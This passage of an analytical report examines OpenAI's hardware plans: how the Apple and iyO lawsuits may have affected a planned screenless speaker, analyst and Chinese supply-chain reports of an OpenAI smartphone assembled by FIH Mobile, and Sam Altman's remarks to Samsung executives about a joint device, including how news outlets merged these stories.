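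The new claim about suppliers bears most directly on the device. *OpenAI Countersues Apple, Accusing It of Stealing Trade Secrets* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI accuses Apple of "coercing and threatening" companies that work for both of them and of demanding to know which of their employees were assigned to OpenAI's projects. A parts maker that depends on iPhone orders might then hesitate to assign its best engineers to OpenAI. Apple could reply, perhaps also truthfully, that it has to know who is working for a rival in order to protect its own designs.

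The accusation gives the January reports limited support. Journalists linked two manufacturers to the device, Luxshare and Foxconn, and both work for Apple. OpenAI has now confirmed that it shares suppliers with Apple, but this does not show that Foxconn is making the speaker.

A few days later, Apple added specific accusations to its case in a filing that put the number of allegedly stolen secrets at 481, as Dent (2026) reported on 1 December in *Apple claims in court filing that OpenAI stole 481 trade secrets*. A precise list is easier to test than a general complaint, because OpenAI can try to show that a particular item was already public or that nobody at the company ever had it. The total is less informative, because Apple decides how to divide its information into separate secrets, and one important manufacturing method could be worth more than hundreds of minor specifications.

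### Whether either case delayed the device

Because of the iyO case, OpenAI lost the name io and, for a while, the use of its introductory film. The case is unlikely to have delayed the hardware, since engineers can finish a speaker before it has a name. The court order could have postponed an announcement under the name io, but it was no longer much of an obstacle once OpenAI had given up that name.

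Apple's lawsuit could do more damage. iClarified's *Apple Lawsuit Threatens to Derail OpenAI's Push for an iPhone Rival* (2026) listed recruiting, product development and supplier relations as at risk. Tan, who runs OpenAI's hardware work, is a defendant in both cases and must spend some of his time with lawyers. These are sensible reasons to expect a delay, but iClarified wrote three days after Apple sued, when there had been little time for one to occur.

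Journalists drew opposite conclusions from Bloomberg's reporting that same day. Mendes (2026), in *OpenAI hardware timeline unchanged after Apple lawsuit*, emphasised that OpenAI was keeping to its planned dates. Dellinger (2026), in *Apple's Lawsuit Leaves OpenAI's iPhone Rival in Limbo*, wrote that the project was stuck until the companies resolved their dispute. Mendes's version is more useful because it reports a plan that readers can check against events. The evidence did not justify the word "limbo" so soon after the complaint.

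The Next Web's later report is the most direct claim of a delay, but without the original and revised dates, we can't tell whether the suit took up a few days of an engineer's time or set OpenAI back several months.

The lawsuit came too late to explain the earlier slip from 2026 to 2027, and Apple's letter of February 2026 probably did too. Apple sent the letter in the same month that OpenAI reportedly gave the court its 2027 date, but The Information had already reported a similar date in January.

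The device may have been delayed since July, but the lack of an unveiling does not show that, because OpenAI could postpone the unveiling by several months and still ship on the planned date. Apple could have searched any published pictures for similarities, and OpenAI was preparing to go public, which gave it another reason to be careful with promises about future products.

The counterclaims may eventually produce better evidence. To win a contract interference claim in California, OpenAI would have to show that Apple actually disrupted an agreement and harmed OpenAI as a result. It might have to submit dates, suppliers' names and the cost of any delay to the court. It would also have an incentive to blame Apple for problems it might have had anyway.

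Faisal gives July 2027 as the trial date. If that date holds and OpenAI ships soon after the end of February, people could be using the speaker for four months before a jury considers whether any of it came from Apple.

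## The reported phone and the proposal to Samsung

In November 2026, while Apple and OpenAI were accusing each other in court, Asian newspapers reported two more hardware projects. Chinese reporters wrote that a Foxconn subsidiary would assemble an OpenAI smartphone, and a Korean newspaper wrote that Altman wanted to make a device with Samsung. The stories have different sources, but some outlets combined them with each other or with the speaker.

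### Kuo's reports of a phone

Reports of the phone began with Ming-Chi Kuo, the analyst who had described a wearable in May 2025. In late April 2026 he wrote that OpenAI was developing smartphone processors with the chipmakers MediaTek and Qualcomm, and that Luxshare was its exclusive partner for system design and manufacturing. He expected mass production in 2028. He said he based the details on his own supply-chain research, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly developing its own smartphone chips with MediaTek and Qualcomm*.

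Kuo gave three reasons for OpenAI to make a phone. He argued that the company could offer a complete AI agent only by "fully controlling both the operating system and hardware," as quoted in HotHardware's *OpenAI May Develop AI-Focused Smartphone Chips With Qualcomm and MediaTek*. He also thought that a phone captures more than any other device about what its owner is doing at a given moment, and that phones would remain among the best-selling personal devices for the foreseeable future.

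The first reason is the most specific to AI. Someone running late might ask ChatGPT to warn her friends and move a restaurant booking. On an iPhone, ChatGPT cannot freely read her messages or operate the restaurant's app, because Apple limits what one app can do with another. If OpenAI controlled the operating system, it could give its agent that access. Kuo expected the phone to handle simple tasks itself and send harder ones to the cloud.

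These are good reasons to want a phone, but not evidence that OpenAI is building one. Kuo researched chips and suppliers, and interpreted his findings as a sign of an "AI agent phone". The Decoder pointed out that the chip could also end up in the devices OpenAI is developing with Ive.

The closest OpenAI came to responding was a post by Altman that it was "a good time to seriously rethink the design of operating systems". *OpenAI Is Building a Smartphone* (Gizchina, 2026) quotes the post alongside Kuo's claims. The post could refer to a phone, but also to new laptop software. Gizchina wrote that Kuo had "confirmed" the project, which an outside analyst cannot do. Qualcomm's shares rose 12 per cent on the day of Kuo's report.

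On 5 May, Kuo brought forward his forecast for the start of mass production to as early as the first half of 2027 and named MediaTek as the leading candidate to supply the chip. He thought OpenAI was hurrying to establish itself in AI devices and perhaps to help a future stock market listing, according to Android Authority's *OpenAI might be fast-tracking its AI phone* (2026). OpenAI had still said nothing about a phone.

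Much of the hardware Kuo described, including the latest memory and storage, would suit any expensive phone. The more distinctive part was an improved image signal processor, which turns raw camera data into a usable picture and would help the phone's AI understand its surroundings. He also listed pKVM, a security feature that many Android phones already have. This is a slight hint that OpenAI would adapt Android, though nobody has reported which operating system it would use. Keverenge considered Android a natural starting point because developers already make apps for it.

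Kuo estimated that OpenAI could ship about 30 million phones over 2027 and 2028 combined. Fortune (2026) reported that he projected 300 to 400 million a year. The larger figure is very unlikely to apply to the same period, and even the smaller one would be ambitious for a company that has never made a phone.

Before Kuo's first report, Qualcomm's chief executive, Cristiano Amon, told Fortune that his company was working with "pretty much all" of the AI companies trying to replace the smartphone. But he expected the replacement to be a wearable device, such as glasses or a pendant, so his remark does not support the claim that OpenAI is making a phone.

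### The Foxconn order

On 18 November, the Chinese newspaper National Business Daily, citing people in the supply chain, reported that Luxshare was working with OpenAI on several products but had not taken on the phone's assembly, possibly because it needed its resources elsewhere (*OpenAI将进军手机市场 供应链人士*, 2026).

The next day, Securities Times' *OpenAI进军手机领域，富士康获组装订单* (2026) named FIH Mobile, a Foxconn subsidiary listed in Hong Kong, as the winner of the assembly order. The one-paragraph report gave no launch date, and its reporter did not yet know the phone's design, the size of the order or the production schedule.

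Wang Biwei (2026), in *OpenAI将进军手机市场 产品最快2027年有望上市*, a report for the financial news service Cailian Press, cited one person in the supply chain who expected the phone to reach the market at the end of 2027 or in 2028. The same person said that FIH would assemble it and that Luxshare, Lingyi iTech and AAC Technologies were involved in components and other work. Wang asked Foxconn about the order but had received no reply by publication.

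| | Kuo, late April | Kuo, 5 May | Chinese newsrooms, 18 and 19 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assembly | Luxshare | Luxshare | FIH Mobile, with Luxshare in a supporting role |
| Chip | MediaTek and Qualcomm | MediaTek the leading candidate | No new details |
| Timing | Mass production in 2028 | Mass production as early as the first half of 2027 | On the market in late 2027 or 2028 |

Three newsrooms published compatible accounts within a day, which is better evidence than one article copied many times, but all three relied on unnamed people in the same industry and may have shared a source. Neither OpenAI nor Foxconn had confirmed the order when Keverenge wrote about it, and four days later Ofonagoro (2026), in *OpenAI's Reported AI Phone*, still relied only on the reports. OpenAI did announce a hardware agreement with Foxconn in November 2025, but it was for data centres.

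The reported date also suggests that the phone is further off than Kuo thought in May. Phones that enter mass production in the first half of a year normally go on sale by autumn. A launch at the end of 2027 would be slightly late on that schedule, and one in 2028 would match his original estimate.

The two manufacturers had also swapped roles since January, when newspapers reported that Foxconn was taking over the first device from Luxshare. In November, Wang Jing (2026) reported in *OpenAI首款AI硬件或于年底启动出货*, for National Business Daily, that Luxshare was the sole manufacturer of the first device and might begin shipping it at the end of the year. That device was separate from the phone. The shipping date does not necessarily conflict with the 2027 release date, because a factory can send finished units to its customer months before they go on sale.

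This account may have support from Luxshare, whose chief operating officer, Li Bin, told investors in August that customised products for an overseas "model company" were progressing very efficiently and would contribute noticeably to results in 2027. Leitech's Chinese analysis *OpenAI首款硬件不是手机！* ("OpenAI's first hardware is not a phone!", 2026) took the customer to be OpenAI, though Li did not name it. If that is right, the product is much more likely to be the speaker than a phone that might not go on sale until the very end of 2027.

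OpenAI's job advertisements mention next-generation AI consumer devices and cover operating systems, cameras, manufacturing and supply chains, according to Phoenix Technology's *消息称OpenAI进军手机市场，富士康旗下公司接单* (2026). The advertisements are first-hand evidence, but they do not settle whether OpenAI is making a phone, because a speaker with a camera needs people with the same skills.

### Whether a phone would contradict Altman

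According to the 2025 press reports, Altman told his staff they were not making a phone. If he meant the first device, a phone in late 2027 or 2028 would not contradict him, because the speaker is due earlier. He also spoke of a "family of devices", which left room for other products.

The Verge's *OpenAI is reportedly launching a phone for ChatGPT* (2026) suggested in May that the phone might come out before Ive's device. That would have contradicted even the narrow reading of Altman's statement, but it now looks unlikely because the speaker would have to be delayed by most of a year.

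However, Altman may have meant the whole project. He and Ive had presented their device as a companion to the iPhone and wanted to wean people off screens, and neither fits well with selling a phone. If he meant that and the recent reports are right, OpenAI has changed its plans. That would not be very surprising, since a company can reasonably decide after a year of work that its AI agent needs a phone, and Bloomberg had already reported in July that OpenAI eventually wanted to make a mobile device to replace the smartphone.

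### What Altman told Samsung

About 50 executives from Samsung's technology, finance and biotechnology businesses attended the 31 October meeting in Yongin, where Altman gave out Codex Micro keyboards. Samsung officials described the meeting as one of a series of leadership sessions on adopting AI, according to Yonhap's *Samsung execs meet Open AI's Sam Altman to discuss AI transformation* (2026), which does not mention a joint device. Altman also met executives from the SK group during his two-day trip. In *샘 올트먼 오픈AI CEO, 삼성·SK 회동*, Park Jong-jin (2026) saw the trip as an effort to strengthen cooperation on AI and chips. Nam mentioned "potential hardware opportunities" between OpenAI and Samsung only in general terms.

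The device proposal became public on 11 November, when the Korean newspaper Financial News published an exclusive, *샘 올트먼 "삼성과 포스트 스마트폰 만들고 싶다"* (2026). Its reporters had obtained Altman's answers from a question-and-answer session after the talk, in which he said he wanted to work closely with Samsung on a joint device.

When an executive asked what kind of device would become people's AI companion, Altman replied, "The next version of the smartphone." He wanted AI, instead of apps, to take the initiative in managing a person's physical and virtual life while disturbing them as little as possible. The device would take in information from the physical world. He said society would have to deal with the risks to privacy and the risk of relying too much on AI.

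Altman was less keen on AI glasses. He thought they would be excellent for personal productivity, but said they made him uncomfortable because technology seems to come between two people when one of them is looking at something else during a conversation. OpenAI may still be considering glasses, but they seem an unlikely choice for the device he wants to make with Samsung.

Financial News wrote that Altman had "proposed" the joint device. In the remarks it quotes, he expresses a wish but gives no terms and doesn't say which company would design, manufacture or sell the product. He was also answering questions from Samsung executives, so he would naturally have sounded enthusiastic about working together. The quotations are in Korean, presumably translated from English, so their exact wording may be unreliable.

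Neither the newspaper nor the other November coverage included confirmation from OpenAI or Samsung, or reported that the companies had signed anything. The exclusive is decent evidence of what Altman said, because the reporters had a record of his answers. It is much weaker evidence that Samsung has agreed to anything, or is even considering the idea.

### How the stories became one

The next day, the Spanish outlet Qué! published *Sam Altman busca en Samsung la fábrica del sucesor del smartphone* (2026). According to the article's summary, Altman wanted Samsung to manufacture OpenAI's first device, a screenless AI speaker that would replace the mobile phone in 2027.

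The original report does not support this. Altman spoke of making a device together, whereas Qué! described Samsung as manufacturing OpenAI's product. Altman called the future AI companion the next version of the smartphone and did not mention a speaker in any of the quoted answers. The Financial News reporters added as background that OpenAI was preparing a device for 2027, probably a screenless speaker smaller than a palm. Luxshare is the reported manufacturer of that speaker.

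The Korean newspaper made the mistake easier to make, though. Its reporters interpreted Altman's remark to mean that he wanted to work with Samsung on the AI device OpenAI was already preparing, as a challenge to Apple. A reader who then came to the background sentence could reasonably conclude that Altman had offered Samsung the speaker. The reporters' interpretation fits poorly with his answer about the smartphone.

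Miranda (2026), in *Sam Altman (OpenAI) quiere que Samsung le ayude a crear el sucesor*, stayed closer to the original and wrote that Altman was seeking to work with Samsung on an AI device that could become the evolution of the smartphone. Matei (2026), in *Sam Altman shared his vision of 'the next version of the smartphone'*, wrote that Altman would like to build one with Samsung.

After the Foxconn story appeared, InternetUA's *Foxconn почала підготовку до виробництва першого смартфона OpenAI* (2026) described the phone and cited the Samsung proposal as confirmation that hardware was a systematic part of OpenAI's plans. Both stories are consistent with that claim, but one cannot confirm the other. Kuo and the Chinese newsrooms do not mention Samsung as a partner on the phone, and Altman does not mention Foxconn in his quoted answers.

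As early as May, TechInsights' *OpenAI's Smartphone Push* (2026) linked the phone to Ive's work, describing it as developed in partnership with his firm, LoveFrom. That is possible, since LoveFrom has design responsibilities across OpenAI, but the published accounts of Kuo's research do not mention it.

### OpenAI's plans beyond the speaker

Altman's answer in Yongin is the best evidence that he wants OpenAI to make more than a home speaker. It also fits his 2025 remarks better than a conventional phone would, because the "next version" of the smartphone could have a small screen or none. The supply-chain reports are more specific but less reliable, and an order for a phone without a known design could change or be cancelled before 2028.

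The joint device and the phone could be the same project. Samsung might supply the chip or the memory for a phone that FIH assembles. But Samsung is one of the world's largest phone makers, and it has reason to be cautious because a phone sold under OpenAI's own name would compete with its products. OpenAI therefore has a reason to explore both a joint device and a phone of its own.

OpenAI has not presented a phone or published a picture of one, and even if the reports are accurate, the phone would not go on sale until late 2027. Altman told a private audience that he would like to make a device with Samsung, but nobody has given a date for it.
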